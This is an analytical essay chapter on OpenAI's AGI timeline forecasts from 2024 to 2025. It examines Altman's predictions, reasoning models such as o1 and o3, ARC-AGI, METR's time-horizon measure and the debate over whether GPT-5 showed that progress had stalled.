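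Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also gave a mixed assessment in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thought more capable models were better aligned by several measures, but that alignment wasn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. A team with a fixed deadline could therefore improve alignment every year and still be further from its goal in 2027 than in 2023, if the systems it had to align became dangerous faster than its methods improved.

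In September 2026 Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, wrote on OpenAI's website that "no one is prepared for the consequences" if machine intelligence keeps rising rapidly. He said the company would keep looking for technical solutions and would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, but that broader measures were needed. OpenAI also acknowledged that month that it did not yet know how to keep recursive self-improvement aligned. It had just described how AI was speeding up its own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). That acceleration could help alignment researchers before July 2027, but it also hastens the arrival of the systems they were supposed to be ready for.

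## January 2024 to July 2025: from "a few thousand days" to knowing how to build AGI

In January 2024, about two months after returning to OpenAI, Altman said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would change the world "much less than we all think", according to CNBC Africa. He also expected it to change jobs less than people thought. In another conversation at Davos, he predicted that the world would "freak out for two weeks" when AGI arrived and that people would then go back to their lives.

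His reason, VentureBeat reported, was that AGI would be a "surprisingly continuous thing", with a new model every year that was a lot better than the last. If progress is that smooth, the world won't change on any particular day.

Altman sounded much calmer than in February 2023, when he had written that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause "grievous harm to the world". The two remarks are compatible if the AGI he now thought close was well short of superintelligence. He also said at Davos that nobody agreed any more on what AGI meant. A less capable AGI could arrive sooner, so "close" and "less important than you think" are partly the same claim.

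### "A few thousand days"

In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay posted on 23 September 2024, Sam Altman wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there."

Counted from the day of the essay, a few thousand days could mean any of these dates:

| Days | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.5 | 16 March 2030 |
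| 3,000 | 8.2 | 10 December 2032 |
| 4,000 | 11.0 | 6 September 2035 |

Altman gave some guidance on what he meant by "a few thousand days" that November on a podcast, Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024). He said he could see the progress of the previous three years continuing for another "three or six or nine" years, and he put nine years at about 3,500 days (it is nearer 3,300). Nine years from the essay is September 2033, four months after the end of the ten-year window that he, Brockman and Sutskever had given in May 2023, so the two timelines are roughly the same.

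Others soon dropped Altman's hedge. According to the podcast's description, he predicted that superintelligence was "just a few thousand days away". When the host, Garry Tan, put the prediction to him in similar words, Altman answered, "Maybe", and called it "our hope, our guess". He added that OpenAI might hit an unexpected wall or be missing something. He was firm only that superintelligence would come eventually.

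TechSpot pointed out that Altman made this prediction while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. The fundraising is a good reason to distrust his enthusiasm, but a weaker reason to think he invented the timeline for investors, since he had signed a statement with a very similar timeline sixteen months earlier.

He argued in the essay that deep learning worked, improved predictably with scale, and was getting more and more resources. He admitted that many details were still open but thought it a mistake to "get distracted by any particular challenge", because "we will solve the remaining problems". Sutskever had made a similar assumption in July 2017, when he told Musk that the right algorithms would be found. Several of the forecasts he based on it failed, but by September 2024 OpenAI had new evidence.

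### Models that think before they answer

Eleven days before the essay, OpenAI had released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. An ordinary language model starts answering straight away, whereas a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought in which it can break a problem into steps, detect mistakes and try other approaches.

OpenAI trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning. It has not published the algorithm, but the textbook version is simple. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem ten times and gets it right twice. A program scores each right attempt 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.2. Training then makes the two right attempts more probable, in proportion to their margin over the average (0.8), and the eight wrong ones slightly less probable, since each is only 0.2 below it. Over a huge number of attempts, habits that tend to lead to right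 answers, such as checking a calculation, become more common, and nobody has to show the model how to reason.

The method fits a plan that Altman says the founders had from the start. He told Tan that a flip chart from an early offsite meeting listed three goals: work out unsupervised learning, solve reinforcement learning and never have more than 120 people. Reasoning models combine the first two, since they are pretrained on unlabelled text and then trained with reinforcement learning. The memory is slightly flattering, because Altman admitted in the same interview that the founders had no idea language models would matter.

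OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 got steadily better with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. The second finding was more surprising, because it meant OpenAI could get better answers from a finished model by using more computation for each answer.

Thinking time helps most on long problems. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, the whole solution is right only 36 per cent of the time. If the model uses extra time to check its work and catches half its errors, each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the whole solution about 60 per cent. But checking doesn't help a model that can't start the problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley found in August 2024 that extra thinking could let a small model beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model already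 sometimes solved. *o1* (2024), a review of the o1 model, quotes their result.

OpenAI reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming, did as well as the top 500 American students in a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad, and beat people with PhDs on a set of questions in physics, biology and chemistry. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on the day of the release that o1 thought for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks". His examples of what might justify the cost included a new cancer drug and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers.

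Reasoning models mattered for timelines because progress from pretraining seemed to be slowing. In late 2024, several laboratories, including OpenAI, were reportedly struggling to improve their models by making them larger. Brown responded that o1 "represents a new scaling paradigm" and that OpenAI was still early in scaling it. If he was right, a slowdown in pretraining would not necessarily delay AGI, because OpenAI had a second way to use computing power to improve its models.

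OpenAI announced its next model, o3, in December 2024. The result that attracted most attention was its score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver looks at a few examples of coloured grids, infers the rule that changes one grid into another, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model can't succeed by remembering answers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported that a preview version of o3 scored 76 per cent on its low compute setting and 87.5 per cent on its high setting, which used about 172 times as much computing. Longer thinking did improve accuracy, but only by about one and a half percentage points for each doubling of computing.

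François Chollet, who created the test, quickly cautioned against reading too much into the score. According to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*, he pointed out that combinations of cheaper programs had already passed 81 per cent. He expected o3 to score under 30 per cent on a second version of the test, even with high compute, and a smart person to score over 95 per cent without training.

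Chollet had good grounds for caution. When the second version of his test came out in March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3-mini both scored zero, Data Phoenix reported. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's public contest and the best entry scored 24 per cent. Later models have scored far higher. Chollet's objection was a good argument against calling o3 AGI, but Altman was confident in the method behind o3, and the objection didn't show that this method would stop improving.

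A harder problem for OpenAI was that reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't easily tell whether a manager made the right decision or a nurse reassured a patient. The o1 results came from mathematics, programming and questions with known answers, so they were weaker evidence than they seemed about the rest of what the Charter calls "most economically valuable work".

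### Three interviews and a forecast

Altman told Tan in November 2024 that for the first time ever he felt "we actually know what to do". He said that building AGI would still take "a huge amount of work" and that there were some "known unknowns", but that the research path was fairly clear.

If OpenAI first knew how to build AGI in November 2024, he spoke too soon in October 2019 when he said, "We figured out how to do it." He nearly conceded this to Tan, saying that the company had been "humbled and badly wrong" many times about matters including how AGI would go.

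He also said he had recently changed his mind about the step from agents to innovators, systems that make discoveries, on OpenAI's five-level scale of AI progress. He had expected it to need at least medium-sized new ideas. Then he saw a demo from a hackathon that Y Combinator had held for o1. A start-up called Camfer had started with an airfoil that couldn't fly and used the model to redesign it repeatedly until it had competitive lift. That demo "and a few others" convinced him that people could get a great deal of innovation from existing models. This seems like little evidence for such a large conclusion. A computer can also score lift, so the demo didn't show how AI would do in fields where results can't be scored that way.

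The interview is best known for an answer that some people misread as a prediction of AGI in 2025. Tan had asked Altman what he was excited about in 2025, not when AGI would arrive. Altman first mentioned AGI, then settled on the child he was expecting. His other statements that winter point to later dates for AGI. In another November interview, on the podcast 20VC, he expected AGI to have "whooshed by" within five years, Windows Central reported, which means by November 2029 at the latest.

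At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December, he guessed that "we will hit AGI sooner than most people in the world think" and that it would "matter much less". He reasoned, as quoted in Time, that the world would mostly go on as before, growth would speed up, and there would be "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. He was forecasting a slow takeoff, the kind he had called safest in February 2023, although at that time he expected even a takeoff that started slowly to be quick at the end.

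He also said that the safety concerns about AGI "don't come at the AGI moment". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* called this a flip-flop and reported that analysts suspected a commercial motive. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, reaching AGI would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI might gain from declaring AGI early and playing down its importance. Altman had said nearly the same thing at Davos eleven months earlier, so it is less likely that he adopted the view for the negotiations of late 2024, though he still had an interest in people believing it.

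The clearest forecast came in an interview with Altman that Bloomberg published on 5 January 2025. He said that AGI "will probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends on 20 January 2029. "Probably" means a better-than-even chance, so the forecast has both a rough probability and a deadline, and it will count against Altman if AGI has not been developed by then. The Charter's trigger also has both, but hardly any of his earlier statements did.

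That still depends on what counts as AGI, which Altman called "a very sloppy term" in the same interview. He had no precise answers about how autonomous or how good it had to be, but he thought many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if a company could hire it as a remote employee who was a great software engineer. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, took this as an admission that he was changing the standard. His new standard is certainly easier to meet than the Charter's, because software engineering is a small part of the economy. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* went further, with a headline saying that OpenAI's new model "Passes AGI Threshold". Altman had been talking about ARC-AGI, and o3 had passed a threshold only on that test.

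Altman made the same forecast to Trump. In a 25-minute phone call days before the inauguration, he told the president-elect that the tech industry would achieve AGI during the new administration, according to three people with knowledge of the call who spoke to the New York Times. The Japan Times (2025), which ran the article, describes the call as preparation for an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of Trump's AI plans. Altman therefore had a commercial reason to make the forecast, but he had given Bloomberg the same timeframe. The sources' account omits the "probably" he used with Bloomberg, though he may have said it to Trump too.

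### "As we have traditionally understood it"

In *Reflections*, a post dated 6 January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He said that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produced. He added that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

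Most of the post is about ChatGPT's first two years and his removal in 2023. He presented no new experiment and didn't explain what he meant by the traditional understanding of AGI. It could be the Charter's definition or the looser idea of a machine that can do whatever a person can. But the word "traditionally" suggests something stricter than the "AGI-ish" software engineer in the Bloomberg interview.

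Predicting when AGI will arrive requires knowing how much work remains and how fast it will go, as well as how to build it. If AGI needs a thousand times the resources of the best system so far, and the resources a laboratory can use grow fourfold every year, it will take five years. If it needs a million times the resources, it will take ten. A laboratory could know how to build AGI in either case and still be wrong about which case it was in. Altman gave his date in the Bloomberg interview, and *Reflections* contains no argument for it.

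Some people online decided that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret, partly because its staff kept posting teasers. The writer Gwern Branwen had also suggested that reasoning models could produce the data to train better successors, and that OpenAI might have reached the point where "o4 or o5 will be able to automate AI R&D". On 20 January Altman posted that "twitter hype is out of control again" and told followers to cut their expectations "100x". OpenAI was not going to deploy AGI the following month, he wrote, "nor have we built it". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, noted that Altman and his colleagues had been promoting the reasoning models.

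The post doesn't contradict *Reflections*, since a company can know how to build something it hasn't yet built. It is also consistent with AGI by 2029. Brown's statement three days earlier is harder to reconcile with the January claim. He saw good reasons for optimism but added that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". If some of those problems had to be solved to get from o3 to AGI, OpenAI had a promising direction but did not yet fully know how to build AGI. Altman might have answered that these were the known unknowns he had mentioned to Tan, in which case "know how" meant something closer to knowing what to try.

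Gary Marcus, still one of the company's main critics, rejected the idea that AGI was "basically a solved problem". Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, was asked whether existing hardware could achieve AGI. He thought the uncertainty was so high that "any categorical declarations just feel sort of ungrounded to me", and gave the difficulties of robotics as one reason. Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's models if AGI arrived, so his scepticism suited his employer. But his point about robotics is strong, because a reasoning model can easily attempt an algebra problem millions of times, while a robot can't make that many mistakes with real objects.

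The two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of AGI. Suleyman's objection matters a great deal if AGI has to do physical work, but hardly at all if it only has to do the job of a remote software engineer. Altman's timeline was not unusual among his competitors. Time noted that Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both thought AI could outsmart people by 2026. AI researchers as a group were more doubtful. In a survey of more than 2,700 of them, the combined estimate was a 10 per cent chance that AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2027.

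Altman generally answered doubters by recalling earlier ones. He told Tan that eminent researchers had once insisted that neural networks weren't really learning or reasoning, while OpenAI looked at its results and saw them "keep getting better". In *Reflections* he conceded that talk of superintelligence sounded like science fiction and wrote that "we've been there before". The critics of 2015 had underrated scale, but that doesn't establish that nothing else is missing. OpenAI had needed a new training method, reinforcement learning on chains of thought, to get from GPT-4 to o1.

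### "Three Observations": a speed without a distance

In *Three Observations*, posted on 9 February 2025, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He said in a footnote that he was not reinterpreting the definition in the Microsoft contract. He then made three claims about the economics of AI.

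He began with the claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In symbols,

I ≈ k × log<sub>10</sub> R

where I is intelligence, R is resources and k is a constant. Multiplying the resources by ten always adds the same amount, k, whether spending goes from $1 million to $10 million or from $10 billion to $100 billion. The resources are mainly training compute, data and inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer. That last item was the new lesson of o1. The scaling laws of 2020 had covered only training.

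He also said that the price of using AI of a given ability falls about tenfold every year. His example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But OpenAI's list price for a million input tokens fell only sixfold, from $30 with GPT-4 to $5 with GPT-4o at its launch. He may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost 15 cents. In a later interview, which The AI Corner summarised, he said that prices had fallen a hundredfold in two years, which is consistent with his tenfold yearly rate.

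His last claim was that the value of each extra unit of intelligence grows super-exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. His conclusion depends on value growing that fast. If every tenfold increase in spending makes AI one step smarter, and every step makes it five times as valuable, costs grow faster than value and investors eventually give up. With super-exponential growth, the multiplier itself keeps rising, say from five to eight to thirteen, and once it passes ten, value grows faster than costs.

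Altman offered no data for this claim, which is the least certain of the three. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and, according to Time, didn't expect a profit until 2029. That doesn't disprove the claim, because most of the value of a cheap technology can go to its users. But investors fund data centres based on the share of the value they expect to keep.

Together, the first two claims come close to a timeline. If AI became ten times cheaper every year to train as well as to use, which Altman didn't claim, a laboratory with a fixed budget would gain one step of intelligence a year. AGI would then arrive in 2028 if it was three steps away and in 2035 if it was ten. Altman never said how many steps away it was. In 2019 Brockman had said AGI was five orders of magnitude away, but not how quickly that gap would close.

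The same trend may explain his most extravagant forecast in the post, that anyone in 2035 should be able to command "the intellectual capacity equivalent to everyone in 2025". Tenfold a year compounds to a factor of ten billion over ten years, and there are about eight billion people. But the calculation works only if one person could already afford AI equal to one human mind in 2025, and such AI would have been AGI.

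He was more careful about the near future. He asked readers to imagine a software agent that could eventually do most tasks of up to a couple of days that an engineer with a few years' experience could do. It would need a lot of supervision, lack the biggest new ideas and be "surprisingly bad" at some things. This proved a good description. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

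### "The takeoff has started"

On 10 June 2025, Altman dropped most of the caution in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can return.) He wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that the "least-likely part of the work" was done.

His main evidence was that AI had begun to speed up research, including research on AI. Scientists had told him they were two or three times as productive as before. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code. Nine months earlier, in *The Intelligence Age*, he had placed AI that helps make better AI "at some point further down the road".

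The scientists' reports are weak support for such a big claim. Altman named nobody, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. A programmer who writes code three times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish, so research as a whole would barely speed up. Altman used the word "if" when he described a much larger speed-up, of ten or 120 times, in which a decade's worth of research takes a year or a month.

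Calling this a takeoff also stretches the word, since a takeoff normally begins at about human level. Altman wrote of 2025 as a year with "something close to AGI", so by his account the takeoff had started before AGI arrived. He thought it would feel manageable from the inside because an exponential curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of any exponential, including a slow one, so it doesn't show how steep the curve was.

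The essay contains three statements tied to particular years, each more hedged than the last. He wrote that "2025 has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work" and that writing code would never be the same. Systems that "can figure out novel insights" would "likely" arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027.

The statement about 2025 was more a description than a forecast, since the year was nearly half over. It was fair for programming, where agents were already doing useful work. In January he had gone further and said that agents might change the output of companies that year. Some software companies could reasonably say that agents had done so, but there was much less evidence outside software. He had named no measure, and because he said "may", the prediction could not have been wrong. The large change in how the leading laboratories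 write their own code became clear in 2026.

Altman's June 2025 forecast for 2026 came true and was his best of the period, though if anything it was too cautious. In 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A sceptic could have called the forecast a safe bet when he made it, because Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found a better way to multiply certain matrices the month before, but nobody could have said the same of the 2026 proofs.

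In 2021 he had predicted that AI would do assembly-line work before it made scientific discoveries. In a 2022 blog post about the image generator DALL·E 2, he observed that AI seemed to be mastering creative work first and physical work last, the reverse of what most people had expected, and wrote that "predictions about AI are very difficult to make". In June 2025 he reversed his 2021 order, putting discoveries a year ahead of robots.

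The forecast for 2027 has a year to run and will be hard to judge, because factory robots have done tasks in the real world since the 1960s. Altman presumably meant robots that can do many different jobs in places not set up for them. He cared about them partly because they could create a second feedback loop. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, he wrote, those robots might run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots, and then more chip plants and data centres. Without something like this, even a very clever AI has to wait for people to build its hardware. In the later interview that The AI Corner summarised, he still expected AI to affect knowledge work well before physical work, with robotics catching up later.

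## August and September 2025: GPT-5 and the dispute over what it showed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two months after Altman wrote that the takeoff had started. Critics treated the model as a test of such claims, and many found it disappointing. The argument that followed was largely about how much one can infer from a single model about when AGI will arrive.

### What people were waiting for

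In March 2024 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, "kind of sucks", meaning in comparison with what was coming. Fortune covered the remark in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (2024). He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. This was easier to test than most of his forecasts, because two of the three models already existed.

It was also a high bar. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes even GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as useful "as a proof of concept, but not for much else". But GPT-4 was good enough for companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley to build it into their products.

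The long wait raised expectations further. Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch thinks OpenAI's next very large model, released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view.

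In February 2025, Altman promised to release GPT-5 within months. In April he delayed the release, partly because combining everything in one system was harder than OpenAI had thought, and said the delay would make the model much better. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he didn't understand himself, and that he had felt useless compared with it. He tried to lower expectations once, after an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad that month, by warning that GPT-5 would not be as good at mathematics. The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*.

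### The launch

At a briefing for reporters, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. He said GPT-5 was the first model that felt like talking to "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He was describing how it felt to talk to the model, which leaves out much of what people with PhDs do, such as working on one problem for years.

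Altman also said that GPT-5 was not AGI. According to Windows Central, he called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but said it was missing "something quite important, or many things quite important". His main example was continuous learning. A language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so if a user corrects a mistake, the model may repeat it later unless it can look the correction up. To Altman, a model that kept learning from what it found after its release would feel like AGI. By September 2026, Brockman no longer saw fixed parameters as an obstacle.

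Altman nonetheless called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI", according to Semafor. The results OpenAI published with it were good but uneven. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the model scores 94.6 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. The earlier reasoning model o3 had scored 88.9 per cent, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in public code, GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent against 74.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a lead of about two bugs. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems, and if GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been 71.5 per cent.

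The improvement in reliability was larger. When it reasoned before responding, GPT-5 was about 80 per cent less likely than o3 to make a factual error in an answer. OpenAI also gave both models questions about images after removing the images. o3 still answered confidently 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.

The result most relevant to the Charter came from an internal test of knowledge work in more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and sales. GPT-5 did at least as well as experts in roughly half the cases. The Charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most valuable work, so ties don't count, and single tasks are easier than whole jobs. Still, a model that matched experts that often was not obviously far from AGI, at least in office work.

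GPT-5 came second to xAI's Grok 4 on both versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles and did no better than o3 on several coding tests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*.

Users' first impressions of GPT-5 were worse than its scores suggested. GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router failed for part of the first day, and Altman said afterwards that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Many early users were therefore judging a weaker model than the one OpenAI had tested. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, the previous default, which some users were fond of.

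### How METR measures progress

Scores out of 100 are a poor guide to progress over many years, because models soon get nearly everything right. METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, instead measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure, which has no upper limit, the 50 per cent time horizon.

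To measure it, they first needed to know how long tasks take people. They hired skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt tasks and timed the ones who succeeded. The 170 tasks ranged from choosing which of four files probably contains a password, which takes seconds, to software projects that take up to about 30 hours. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and a program scored the results. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as

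p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that models could do tasks with 80 per cent reliability only if the tasks were about five times shorter, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

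METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. With the same β, the slope of the curve relating success to task length, it would succeed at about 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks and 20 per cent of eleven-hour ones. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. Success rates varied even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed on every attempt at about another third.

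Since 2019, the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, so at that pace the best model in August would have reached about 85 minutes. GPT-5 reached 137, closer to the 127 that a four-month doubling time would give. This comparison is rough because it starts from a single model, but METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also suggested that recent progress might be faster than the long-term trend.

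Kwa and colleagues had calculated that, if the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. GPT-5's horizon would have to double a little over six times to reach that length, which would take until about March 2029 at seven months per doubling, or about September 2027 at four months.

A month-long horizon would not be AGI, however. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers a computer can score, and models do worse on messier work. The people METR timed were also new to the code they were working on. On a few real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to GPT-5's tasks, a horizon of 137 minutes would equal 8 to 27 minutes of a maintainer's work.

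METR had other evidence of this gap. The progress report summarised a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their own projects when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. METR also tried an AI agent on some of the same tasks, and its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. Models could therefore be improving quickly by METR's measure while adding little to the work of experts.

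### The case that progress had stalled

Gary Marcus wrote at the launch that GPT-5 "is not the huge leap forward people long expected" (Fortune, 2025). Early testers told Reuters that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. An improvement of that size fell short of the standard Altman had set in March 2024.

Specialists who tried the model were no more enthusiastic. Wildeford summed up their view as "meh" in *GPT-5*. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests models, noticed no real improvement in mathematics, and a leading election forecaster didn't find GPT-5 good at forecasting. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist, told the BBC that AI companies needed to keep up the hype to stop a bubble from bursting.

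Marcus, who had argued since at least 2018 that deep learning lacked something AGI would need, took GPT-5 as evidence that making models larger would not supply it. He reasoned that if years of work and enormous spending had produced only a modest improvement, AGI was not near. The Conversation (2025) suggested that GPT-5 might mark the end of ever more complicated models. GPT-5's use of a router made this somewhat plausible, since OpenAI had improved its product partly by choosing better among several models.

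### Answers to the stall argument

Epoch AI answered that people were underestimating how far models had come since GPT-4. By METR's measure, the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first increase took about 33 months and the second 29, so the horizon doubled roughly every six months in both periods.

GPT-5's gain felt smaller because people had already seen most of it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, among others. If a 25-fold increase in the horizon is split into five equal steps, each step is only a 1.9-fold increase. Few people went straight from the GPT-4 of March 2023 to GPT-5, except perhaps some who rarely used ChatGPT. Altman had wanted progress to feel like this, and had told his audience at Davos that it would be "surprisingly continuous".

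But Epoch's answer relies on METR's measure, which mostly covers software, where reasoning models had improved most. The measure can't show that progress was equally fast in law or nursing.

Another answer concerned how much compute went into GPT-5. Transformer noted that each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and that on this pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations for pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning had become a more efficient way to improve a model. Until 2024, laboratories typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers all later training. The new methods let them cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining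 and $2 million of the new post-training could match an older one that had cost $202 million.

OpenAI might have built an even better model by applying these methods to one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thought OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute for that while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. If so, GPT-5 did not test whether larger pretraining runs still improved models.

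Marcus could have replied that GPT-4.5 was such a test and had gone badly. This is the best version of the stall argument, but GPT-4.5 had only about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, ten times the compute lowers a model's prediction error by 11 per cent, while a full generation's hundredfold increase lowers it by 21 per cent. GPT-4.5 was therefore about half a generation's advance, and OpenAI released it without reasoning training. Its disappointing performance is still a reason to doubt that pretraining alone was worth the cost.

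Epoch AI also expected the new method to reach a limit. Post-training compute could grow about tenfold every four months only because it had started so small. At that rate, it would go from 1 per cent of the pretraining budget to matching it in eight months, and every further increase would then be expensive. Epoch therefore expected such rapid growth to last not much more than a year, and GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. This was a better argument for a slowdown in 2026 than GPT-5's scores were.

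### Forecasts after the launch

GPT-5 could fit the trend in AI progress and still be a reason to expect AGI later. Some forecasters had thought that far more reinforcement learning might produce a sudden leap in 2025. Suppose one of them gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within three years, and thought the chance of a leap that year was 50 per cent if AGI was that close and 5 per cent if it wasn't. After a year with no leap, the forecaster should lower the 20 per cent estimate to about 12 per cent.

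Several forecasters moved their dates later that autumn. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In November he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own timeline was around 2030. GPT-5 was only part of his reason, since he was reacting to the whole year. A change of a year or two is also much smaller than the one Marcus was recommending.

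### What Altman and Brockman replied

A week after the launch, Altman had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco and admitted that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout", according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. He meant mainly the sudden removal of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already restored for paying users. He defended GPT-5 by pointing to demand, saying that developer traffic had doubled in 48 hours and that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", according to OODA Loop. This was a good answer to people who thought the product had failed, but a weak one to Marcus, because a faster and cheaper model can be popular without being much closer to AGI.

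At the same dinner he predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. He also said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computers to offer them to the public. If so, progress had continued out of public view. The olympiad result was some evidence for his claim, though outsiders couldn't test the models.

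On CNBC the same month, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". He still expected AI to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as mathematics within two years, according to *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025).

Brockman gave a more technical reply on launch day, describing pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time as multiplying one another's effects, according to TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025). If each made a model three times better, all three together would make it 27 times better. A company could then keep improving its models for a while without larger pretraining runs, as OpenAI had just done. But Brockman's view also implies that neglecting pretraining reduces the benefit of everything else. In Latent Space's *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*, he discussed why reinforcement learning was still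 scaling and one limit on it, which was the time a model has to wait when it learns by acting in the real world.

By the autumn Altman was less apologetic. In a WIRED interview headlined *Sam Altman Says the GPT-5 Haters Got It All Wrong*, he argued that opinion had shifted in GPT-5's favour and that scientists were finding it useful in their research.

### Berlin: "I'd be very surprised"

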